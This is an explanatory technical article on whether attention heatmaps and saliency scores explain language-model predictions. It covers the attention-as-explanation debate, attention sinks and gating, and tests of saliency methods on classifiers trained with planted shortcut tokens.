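Attention heatmaps in translation can be compared with a reference, but there is no reference for how much weight "waste" should get in a film review. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) therefore tested whether attention weights in classifiers agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights lead to a different prediction. Both should hold if the heatmap explains the prediction.

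Their main models had a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles by topic and finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, along with some question answering and inference. For a yes-or-no task, the model's output is

ŷ = σ(θ·Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ))

where hₜ is the hidden state at word t, αₜ is its attention weight, θ is a learned vector, and σ turns the total into a probability. The second form shows that the total is a weighted average of one score per word.

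To test whether attention agrees with another measure of importance, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by how much deleting each one changed the output. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.3 for film reviews and at most 0.14 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

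They also compared attention with gradient-based saliency. On the classification tasks, τ averaged between 0.08 and 0.47. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, the average rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. This suggests that agreement was low because the encoder mixes information between words, which may also explain the shifted translation grid. An LSTM's hidden state at "was" can contain information about "waste", but the heatmap will colour "was".

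Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, this change was small even when the original heatmap had one very bright word.

Next they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original without moving the output by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights α and β by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

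JSD(α, β) = ½ Σₜ αₜ log(αₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σₜ βₜ log(βₜ/mₜ), where mₜ = (αₜ + βₜ)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two heatmaps is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

One film review ends by calling the film a waste of time. The original heatmap highlighted "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. With different attention weights, which highlighted "was" instead, the model gave the same probability.

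The formula helps explain this. Suppose three words in a negative review have scores of −3.9, −4.0 and −4.1. Any weighted average lies between −4.1 and −3.9, so the probability stays between 0.016 and 0.020 whatever the heatmap looks like. Attention can change the prediction only if the scores differ, and an LSTM that encodes the gist of the review at every position will make them similar.

The diabetes task was an exception. When a discharge summary indicated diabetes, moving the attention changed the output substantially. Jain and Wallace suspect that nearly all the evidence in those summaries comes from a few telltale words.

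Their result means that a developer debugging such a classifier cannot conclude that a word caused the output just because it is bright in the heatmap. To check, the developer has to delete the word and run the model again. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a related 2019 experiment by Serrano and Smith, who had to remove a considerable number of tokens before the classifier changed its decision.

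However, Jain and Wallace did not prove that the original heatmaps were wrong. They acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce their substitute weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations.

### The reply: train a whole model to disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, built their reply on those two concessions. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead adjusted the weights directly and separately for each text. This gave them a lot of freedom, because a film review in their data averages 179 words, so they had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention may offer an explanation without being the only one, so finding a second heatmap does not make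 the first one false.

They proposed four tests, and ran them on the yes-or-no tasks.

The simplest test in Wiegreffe and Pinter's "Attention is not not Explanation" is to give every word the same weight and retrain the model. On the two news tasks, this lowered F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by less than one point. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace's results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about attention in models that do need it.

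Another test was to train the same model eight times from different random starting values. The heatmaps hardly changed for short film-review sentences (SST), but they varied a lot for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, so a very different substitute heatmap is less surprising there.

They then trained complete adversary models to match the original model's outputs on the whole training set while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original's. A setting, λ, controlled the balance between these two goals. Such an adversary produces its own weights for any new text, so this method addresses the complaint about freedom.

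| Task | F1, normal attention | F1, equal weights | F1, adversary | JSD from normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

The adversaries matched or nearly matched the original models' accuracy, with clearly different heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that these differences are smaller than the ones Jain and Wallace found. That is true of the results in their table, but their appendix reports larger differences at a higher λ. On IMDb, an adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and still had an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, F1 fell considerably, to 0.690, at a divergence of 0.646. Jain and Wallace's conclusion therefore holds almost entirely for film reviews, but for diabetes the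 original attention was much harder to replace without losing accuracy.

The last test is the best argument for attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that processes each word on its own, with its attention weights fixed to those of another model. With weights from the normal LSTM, it reached an F1 of 0.905 on IMDb, compared with 0.863 for equal weights and 0.700 for an adversary's weights. The normal weights also did better than the adversary's on SST and diabetes, but the two were level on anaemia. So in most of these tasks, normal attention, unlike the adversary's, picks out words that are informative by themselves.

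This is useful for finding problems in the data. If the highlighted words in a set of hospital notes are doctors' names, the names probably predict the diagnosis, and the data need cleaning. But the test only shows what a second model can do with the highlighted words, so it doesn't establish how the first model used them. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the existence of adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

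Neither side's method settles the dispute for other tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an adversary trained to copy the original model's mistakes will tend to exploit the same patterns in the data and so end up with similar attention. This would make attention look harder to replace than it is. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), adversarial training failed to produce different attention for question answering and inference. Heatmaps may be easiest to replace in the kind of classification that the dispute was about.

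A developer with a classifier of this type can borrow two easy checks from the dispute: retraining with equal attention weights, and retraining from a few other random starting points. If accuracy stays the same with equal weights, or the heatmap changes with every start, the colours aren't worth interpreting. If the heatmap passes, it can suggest which words to delete first. It helps to know in advance which words shouldn't matter, and *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) makes the same point about using attention weights to diagnose problems.

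### Attention when a language model ignores an instruction

The 2019 experiments used small classifiers with one set of weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied the same issue in a language model. The prompt contains a question and an instruction not to use a particular word, but the model sometimes uses it anyway. A natural guess is that naming the forbidden word draws attention to it and away from "Do not".

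The study measured how much attention, averaged over heads, went to each part of the prompt at the step where the model either produced the forbidden word or avoided it. It focused on the cases with the strongest pressure towards that word, where most failures occur.

| Part of the prompt | Attention in failures | Attention in successes |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
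| "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The forbidden word got about twice as much attention as "Do not" in both the successes and the failures, so this pattern can't explain why some attempts failed. A developer who opened the heatmap of only a single failure might well mistake the pattern for the cause.

The study describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, not a direct indicator of what information the model uses. The same weights can pass on different information if the vectors at those positions differ, and later layers can process that information differently. Averaging over heads could also hide one that behaves differently in failures. Only altering that head would show whether it caused them, as with the head that Vig linked to gender bias.

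## Attention concentrated on the first token

Many attention heatmaps of decoder-only models look almost the same whatever the input text, with the first token's column bright from top to bottom and most of the grid dark. For *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran 300 film-review sentences, school maths problems and programming tasks through the small version of GPT-2. Tokens in the second half of an input gave 56.3% of their attention to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. The average leaves out earlier tokens, which have few other tokens to attend to. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a newer model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in layer 21.

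A heatmap can't show whether heavy attention to the first token is a defect, because it doesn't show what effect that attention has on the model. A developer seeing the pattern for the first time could easily take it for a bug, since in many models the first token only marks the start of the text and seems to contain nothing useful.

### How the attention sink got its name

As Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named the pattern the attention sink while trying to run models efficiently on very long streams of text. To save memory, they kept only the most recent tokens available to attention. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out, when the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens permanently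 available fixed the problem, so the model depended on these tokens even though they had almost no meaning.

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues connected sinks to massive activations, which are a few numbers in a hidden state that can be thousands of times larger than the rest. They usually occur at the same token as the sink. On a heatmap of hidden states, they would appear as a few extreme cells at the first token, always in the same dimensions. Because the two patterns occur together, it seemed plausible that one causes the other.

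### How a head attends to nothing

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a widely discussed explanation, which starts from the rule that attention weights sum to 1. A head therefore can't give every token a low weight.

In an invented example, a head can attend to only two ordinary tokens, and neither contains anything useful to it. If the scaled comparisons between its query and their keys are 0.4 and 0, the attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Lowering both comparisons by 10 leaves the weights unchanged, because only the difference between the comparisons matters. If the tokens' value vectors (the transformed vectors that the head adds up) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the head outputs (0.6, 0.4), even though neither token is relevant.

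If the head can also attend to the first token, which has a comparison of 3.1 and a value vector of (0, 0), the weights become 0.90 for the first token and 0.06 and 0.04 for the others. The output shrinks to (0.06, 0.04), so the head contributes almost nothing.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write this as

output = (1 − a₁) · Σⱼ ãⱼvⱼ, where ãⱼ = aⱼ/(1 − a₁)

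Here a₁ is the weight on the first token, and the sum runs over all the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. The factor 1 − a₁, which is 0.10 in the example, sets how much the other tokens contribute to the head's output.

Some real heads seem to work this way. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces two examples from earlier research. A head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. A head in Llama 2-7B has varied attention patterns on computer code but concentrates its attention on the first token on Wikipedia text. A developer who looked at the Llama head only on ordinary prose might wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

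The first token's value vector isn't exactly zero, however. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that it is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head and points slightly away from the others. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), the sink actively suppresses the other tokens' contributions because it points in the opposite direction. In the invented example, a value vector of (−0.08, −0.06) for the first token would change the output from (0.06, 0.04) to about (−0.01, −0.01), cancelling most of the remaining output.

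*Contribution Weights* tested this by setting the first token's value vector to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before the change, the outputs of the heads with the shortest output vectors were roughly perpendicular to the value vectors of ordinary tokens or pointed away from them. Afterward, they lined up with those vectors. Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value vector to zero barely reduces performance. Both findings can be true, because a very short output vector can change direction without affecting the model much.

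### What a gate does to the sink

If heads use the first token to switch themselves off, they should stop doing so when they have another way to switch off. Qiu and colleagues provided one by adding a gate to the output of each head:

gated output = output × σ(xW)

x is the hidden state of the current token and W is a learned matrix. The gate values σ(xW) lie between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 nearly removes that part of the output. With this gate, first-token attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers, fell from about 1053 to about 94. The gated model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 5.76 instead of 6.03.

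A gate adds parameters and changes the mathematics in other ways, so this result alone doesn't prove that switching off made the difference. The other versions Qiu and colleagues trained are more informative.

| Gate | First-token attention | Mean largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1053 |
| Separate value for every number in each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 98 |
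| Same values for all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Same values for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Values that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |
| Gate on the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 |

The gate that can't fall below 0.5, and so can't close, is the best control. It has the same form and number of parameters as the most effective gate, but it hardly changed the sink. The gate with fixed values reduced the sink only slightly more, which suggests that the sink shrinks only if a head can switch off for some tokens and not others.

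Gating only the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues say this did not reduce the attention sink, although they report a drop of more than a third in the first token's share of attention. A strong sink still remained without very large activations, so the two effects can be separated.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) separated them more thoroughly in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch and changed one thing at a time. Their sink ratio is roughly the share of heads in which the first token gets a large part of the attention, so it isn't directly comparable with Qiu and colleagues' percentages.

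| Change | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention or feed-forward block | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each number separately | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate that depends on the current hidden state | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate that depends only on position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 |

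Changes to normalisation made the massive activations much smaller but left the sinks in place. Training without short contexts made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Neither pattern should therefore be used as a measure of the other.

The gate also has this effect in smaller models. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained Pythia-410M, an open model design with 410 million parameters, with and without the gate.

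| Measurement on Pythia-410M | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention weight on the first token | 0.084 | 0.013 |
| Gradient at the first token's value vector, relative to other tokens | 25.4 | 5.67 |
| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 320 | 67.4 |

The weight of 0.084 is much smaller than 46.7% partly because it is an average over all layers, and the sinks in this model were concentrated in the middle and later ones. If attention were perfectly even over these 512-token texts, the first token's average weight would be 0.013, the same as in the gated model. In a larger version with 2.8 billion parameters, the gate reduced the weight from 0.147 to 0.011.

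The gradient is large because every later token that attends to the first one sends part of its error signal back through the first token's value vector, where the signals add up. When Kim and colleagues recalculated this gradient with the gate removed and everything else held fixed, it was much larger, which shows that the gate weakens the signal directly as well as by reducing attention. Earlier research they cite suggests that this build-up helps produce massive activations, although Sun and colleagues' results show that large activations can also occur with few sinks.

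### Softmax or an early layer?

Researchers disagree about why attention concentrates on the first token. Some attribute it to softmax, the formula that makes the attention weights sum to 1. Others trace it to an early layer that turns the first token's hidden state into nearly the same vector whatever the token is.

The strongest theoretical support for the softmax explanation comes from Ran-Milo, who studied a task in which a model must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proved that a one-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position other than the trigger. If it gave noticeable weight to ordinary tokens at those positions, its output could be close to zero only if those tokens had value vectors close to zero, which would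 leave it nothing to average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees this concentration only in at least one layer and at one position.

Ran-Milo also proved that attention without the sum-to-1 rule can solve the task with no weight on the first token. Results from real language models are consistent with this. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks when they used sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) kept softmax but added a learned empty slot that belongs to no token, where heads could put weight harmlessly. In one version, the empty slot took 18.6% to 34.6% of all attention, and the first position got less than 1% of the attention that went to real tokens.

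None of this explains why models without an empty slot choose the first token in particular. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced that choice through the early layers of Llama-2-7B:

1. The first token can attend only to itself. Later tokens receive an average of several value vectors, and averaging smooths out differences, so the first token's vector stands out.
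2. A few units in an early feed-forward layer respond strongly to this unusual vector and write enormous values into a few of its dimensions. These are the massive activations.
3. The next layer rescales every vector to a standard size before computing attention. One dimension is now so large that the others shrink to almost nothing. In layer 2, the largest component of the first token's vector was 263 times the average component.
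4. The first token therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and many heads produce queries that match it.

Li and colleagues tested the first step by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token, and it became a new sink. Exaggerating how far that token's attention output differed from the average also made it a sink, but simply making the output longer did not. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a lack of averaging can turn a token into a sink.

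Other measurements fit this account. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the items produced massive activations in every model. The same items rarely did so later in a text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the massive activations in Qwen3-4B first appear in layer 7, and that sinks appear in the next layer.

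GPT-2 produces the same heatmap by a somewhat different mechanism. It adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. When Ran-Milo and colleagues replaced the vector for position 1 with the one for position 2, first-token attention fell from 56.3% to 1.7%. Erasing the first token's own embedding instead left first-token attention at 56.1%. The sink also depended on a constant that GPT-2 adds to its queries, and removing that constant lowered first-token attention to 25.1%. Many other models develop sinks without such a constant, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains all sinks.

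The softmax and early-layer explanations partly answer different questions. Softmax explains why a head has to put surplus attention weight somewhere, and the early layers explain why the first token is such a convenient place for it. Li and colleagues call their account complementary to the softmax one.

Some experiments don't decide between these explanations. Li and colleagues agree that sigmoid attention removes sinks, but they attribute this to the first token no longer standing out. They also trained 152-million-parameter models that kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size, and the sinks largely disappeared. This result doesn't rule out softmax as the cause, because rescaling also amplifies small outputs, so attending to the first token would do little to keep a head's output small.

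Sun and colleagues' results show that neither explanation is complete. Their model with a sink ratio of 61.0% had no massive activations, so sinks can form without them. The models they trained without short contexts had far fewer sinks despite still using softmax, so the sum-to-1 rule isn't enough to explain sinks either. Sun and colleagues argue that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough to predict the next one. Rizwan and colleagues found that the training task also matters, since changing only the task removed almost all of the sink from a model with about 1 million parameters. But the gate didn't have its usual effect in their models, so their results may not apply to large models.

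### Is the sink a defect?

Attention concentrated on the first token, called an attention sink, is mostly not a problem for ordinary use. Sinks emerge as models learn to predict text well, and poor training can prevent them. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a learning rate that was too low reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 18.6% and raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. Doubling the training data raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and improved perplexity to 9.5. In a model with an ordinary design, a missing first-token column in the heatmap could therefore be a better reason to suspect a training problem than a bright one.

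Shi and colleagues likewise argue that sinks have a function. They masked some of the dimensions that keep the first token's vector rigid, which weakened the sinks without removing them. Qwen3-4B then scored slightly higher on several tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score rose from 53.8 to 54.3. The gain is small, but it suggests that sinks can be stronger than necessary.

Massive activations and sinks cause problems in more specialised settings. Massive activations make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision, because a few huge values widen the range the format has to cover. Sinks may also make it harder to extend a model to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without a gate on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two versions scored almost the same on RULER, a test of long-context skills (79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without).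 They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how positions are encoded, and the gated model scored 58.8 while the ungated one scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the sink pattern adapts badly to the new position encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation.

### Current models and long texts

Whether a developer sees the bright column now depends on the model's design. Fu and colleagues list Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen2 and 3 among the models with ordinary attention, which have the column. OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 have a learned sink, an extra term in the softmax formula:

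aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (Σₘ exp(sₘ) + exp(c))

Here sⱼ is the scaled comparison for token j, and c is a learned number. The token weights now sum to less than 1. A heatmap of the tokens alone omits the remainder, which is worth plotting as an extra column. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gates instead.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which accepts up to 1 million tokens, combines gates with linear attention. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of computing softmax weights for every earlier token. Those layers have no ordinary attention grid to plot. The other 24 have gates, but the Kimi K3 report gives test scores without measuring sinks. Good scores at 1 million tokens can't show whether the sink is gone, and Rizwan and colleagues warn that a model without sinks might still read the middle of a long text poorly.

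In long texts, the brightest column may not be the first. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that additional sinks emerged in the middle layers of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on competition maths problems, at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530. Such sinks were weak or absent in small base models and became more prominent after further training on mathematics.

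Kim and colleagues saw a similar spread when they trained Pythia-410M on longer texts. Increasing the test length from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens cut the weight on the first token from 0.015 to 0.008, but the average weight on the strongest sink columns stayed at 0.058. Nearly half of the sinks they examined outside the first position in two models were at separators such as full stops, commas and line breaks. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had found a similar pattern with final full stops in translation.

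A marker between documents can also become a sink. When Kim and colleagues inserted one halfway through a text, it was the strongest sink in 91% of cases in the ungated model. Someone who joined several documents in one input could mistake the resulting heatmap column for evidence that the model was using the boundary to understand the text.

### Debugging with a bright first column

In a model with ordinary attention, a bright first column is no reason to suspect a bug. It is more useful to compare the heatmap with one from a healthy model of the same design on the same text. The column also doesn't reveal a head's purpose, because even a weight of 0.90 on the first token may add almost nothing to the head's output. This is true largely regardless of the general dispute over whether attention explains a model's behavior.

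Developers often want to hide the first token's column to see the fainter pattern beside it. They can remove that token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, but they should show the factor 1 − a₁ next to the heatmap. In the invented example, rescaling turns weights of 0.06 and 0.04 into 0.6 and 0.4, so without that factor, a head that contributes almost nothing would appear to attend strongly to two words.

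Heatmaps of gated models can mislead in the opposite way, by making an idle head look active. They have no bright column to mark the head as idle, and a clear pattern may belong to a head whose gate is almost shut. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' best model was only 0.116. Fu and colleagues found that a minority of heads made most of the contribution in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next as well as in Llama 3.1, so removing the sink doesn't make the idle heads active. Multiplying each head's pattern by its gate, or plotting the size of its output, would show which heads are worth inspecting.

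The heatmaps correctly showed that attention concentrates on the first token in many models. But they couldn't show that heads were using that token to switch off, and they made sinks and massive activations look like a single phenomenon. Researchers found that the two were distinct by training models with different gates, normalisation and context lengths. Retraining a large model to explain one column isn't practical for most developers, but they can set a token's value vector to zero or block its attention to earlier tokens without retraining. Either change tests a suspicion about a particular column more directly than another heatmap would.

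## Token heatmaps tested on classifiers with planted shortcuts

Jain and Wallace showed that attention and saliency often rank words differently, but they could not show which ranking is right, because nobody knew which words their classifiers depended on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut in the training data. If a classifier then depends on a planted word, a faithful heatmap has to highlight it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* to test four common kinds of saliency score.

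### Four ways to score a token

Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i and f(x) the classifier's output for one class. Three of the four scores use the gradient gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, a vector of the rates at which f changes with each component of xᵢ.

**Gradient norm** is the length of this vector:

‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … )

It measures how strongly f could react to a small change in the embedding, whatever the direction. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token counts for or against the class. (A variant adds up the absolute values of the components instead, with almost the same results.)

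**Gradient times input** is the dot product gᵢ·xᵢ. It estimates how much f would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. The estimate would be exact if f were linear. A negative score means the token counts against the class.

**Integrated gradients** averages the gradient over m steps between a baseline b, which stands for missing information, and the real input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b))

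The averaging deals with saturation, where f has levelled off and its gradient is close to zero even though the token matters. For example, suppose the input is a single number and f(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the first two scores are also 0. The average gradient between a baseline of 0 and the input of 2 is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly how much f increases from the baseline to the input.

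**LIME** needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the text with random tokens masked or deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The scores are the weights wᵢ that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)²

where zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps token i and 0 if it doesn't, and π(z) gives more influence to copies that are closer to the original text.

### One token on two heatmaps

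Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1). Its gradient norm is √(0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.12, but its gradient-times-input score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 = 0, so the token is bright on the gradient-norm heatmap and blank on the other. Both calculations are correct. Moving the embedding in the direction of the gradient would change the output quickly, but shrinking it slightly towards zero would barely change the output, because the effects of the two components cancel out.

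Bastings and colleagues give a real example from a BERT sentiment classifier, in which the token "eastwood" scored highest in its sentence by gradient norm, lowest by gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to good reviews could find support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that saliency methods still give inconsistent results for the same text and model, and that some systematically favour certain words or positions.

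### Planting the shortcut

Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that did not occur in the original data, here called A, B and C, and used them to build three types of shortcut for tasks with two classes:

- **Single token:** A means class 0, and B means class 1.
- **Token in context:** A and B have these meanings only if C is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** A followed by B means class 0, and B followed by A means class 1.

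The last two types imitate a known problem with IMDB film reviews, where classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10". The "3" alone predicts nothing, and neither do the same words scattered through the review in another order.

To create a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues copied a text from the original data, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the shortcut alone. These examples made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single planted tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reveal the label.

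The tests used BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on each of three English datasets: short film-review sentences (SST2), full IMDB reviews (about ten times longer), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

Two checks, on a test set in which every text contained a shortcut, confirmed that the classifiers used it. Classifiers trained on the mixed data got between 99.7% and 100% of these texts right, while classifiers of the same design trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. The second check was needed because high accuracy alone might have come from ordinary sentiment words. The 50% shows that only the planted tokens predicted the labels. Mixed training lowered average accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

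### Precision and rank

Each saliency method ranks the tokens of a text from most to least important. Precision at k is the share of the k planted tokens that appear among the top k, averaged over all texts, where k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other ninth, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 9. A perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a mean rank of k.

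The table gives the range of precision over the three single-token datasets and the six two-token ones. For integrated gradients and LIME, which have several settings, it shows one of the better versions.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
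| Integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

No method was best for both networks. Gradient norm, the simplest, was clearly the best for BERT, where it found nearly every planted token. On the LSTM it scored about 0.5 on the six of nine datasets with two-token shortcuts, so it may well have found only one token of each pair. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of them on BERT.

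Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it. That could explain why gradient norm succeeded on BERT, but not why gradient times input failed. Gradient times input may have failed because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the first layer. Changing an embedding's length then has little effect on the output, so the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the embedding and their dot product is close to zero, as with the token (2, −1). This would also explain why integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave the same precision as gradient times input on all nine BERT datasets.

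The mean ranks show that gradient times input often gave the shortcut a strongly negative score. On the single-token version of SST2, its precision with BERT was 0.29 and its mean rank was 17. When the planted token wasn't ranked first, its rank must therefore have averaged about 23, in sentences of only about 20 tokens. In those cases it was usually at the very bottom. On a heatmap with separate colours for positive and negative scores, the token might still have stood out, but as evidence against the class it had in fact decided.

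In other cases, a method with low precision still ranks the shortcut near the top. Gradient norm had a precision of only 0.37 for the single-token shortcut in the LSTM trained on toxic comments, but the mean rank was 2, so a developer looking at the brightest few tokens would probably have seen it. Gradient times input had a similar precision, 0.35, for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB reviews on the same type of network, but the mean rank was 212, which is further down the list than a developer would read.

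Success on an easy shortcut did not reliably predict success on a harder one. The method that scored 0.35 had perfect precision on the single-token version of the same reviews.

Settings that might not appear in a heatmap's caption also made a large difference. With integrated gradients on BERT, replacing the all-zero baseline with the embedding of BERT's mask token raised precision on single-token SST2 from 0.29 to 0.71. Computing the gradients from the final probability instead of the raw score brought it back down to 0.48. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 barely helped. On single-token toxic comments with BERT, LIME's precision rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000.

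### Why an earlier study found only 12%

A few months earlier, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) had planted a single-token shortcut in SST reviews and got a much worse result, reported in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of the training examples, then trained BERT. The planted word had the highest score in only 12.1% of cases with the gradient and 13.5% with integrated gradients. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that saliency heatmaps are nearly useless for finding even the simplest shortcut.

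The difference lies largely in how they turned the gradient vector into a single score. Instead of taking its length, they averaged its components, in order to keep the sign. But positive and negative components cancel out in an average:

| Invented gradient | Norm | Average |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | 3.16 | −1 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The output is far more sensitive to the first two tokens, but the third has the highest average gradient. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradients of their own BERT classifier on SST2 with a planted single-token shortcut, precision in finding the shortcut fell from 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.43.

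That is still three times the earlier figure, so averaging probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the planted word to match each review's real sentiment, so their classifier could get these reviews right from ordinary words, and the planted word may not always have been the most important one. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by making the label independent of the review.

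### How far the results carry

All the planted shortcuts consisted of one or two particular tokens, which suits heatmaps because they can colour only tokens. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also examined a different kind of shortcut, in a task where the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers often predict that it does when the two sentences share most of their words. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap might then highlight every word, since every word contributes to the overlap, and a reader would be unlikely to guess that the classifier was relying on overlap.

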